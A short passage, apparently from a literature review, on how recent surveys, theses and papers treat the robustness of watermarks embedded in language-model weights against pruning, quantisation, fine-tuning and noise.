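Robustness is also the main theme in broader accounts. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes weight watermarks for language models as resistant to pruning, quantisation, fine-tuning and tampering. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, sets out to measure the effectiveness and robustness of watermarks in language-model weights, using attacks that include added noise, quantisation and pruning. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) lists security as a requirement alongside robustness, but pairs security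 with stealth, much as Uchida and colleagues did.
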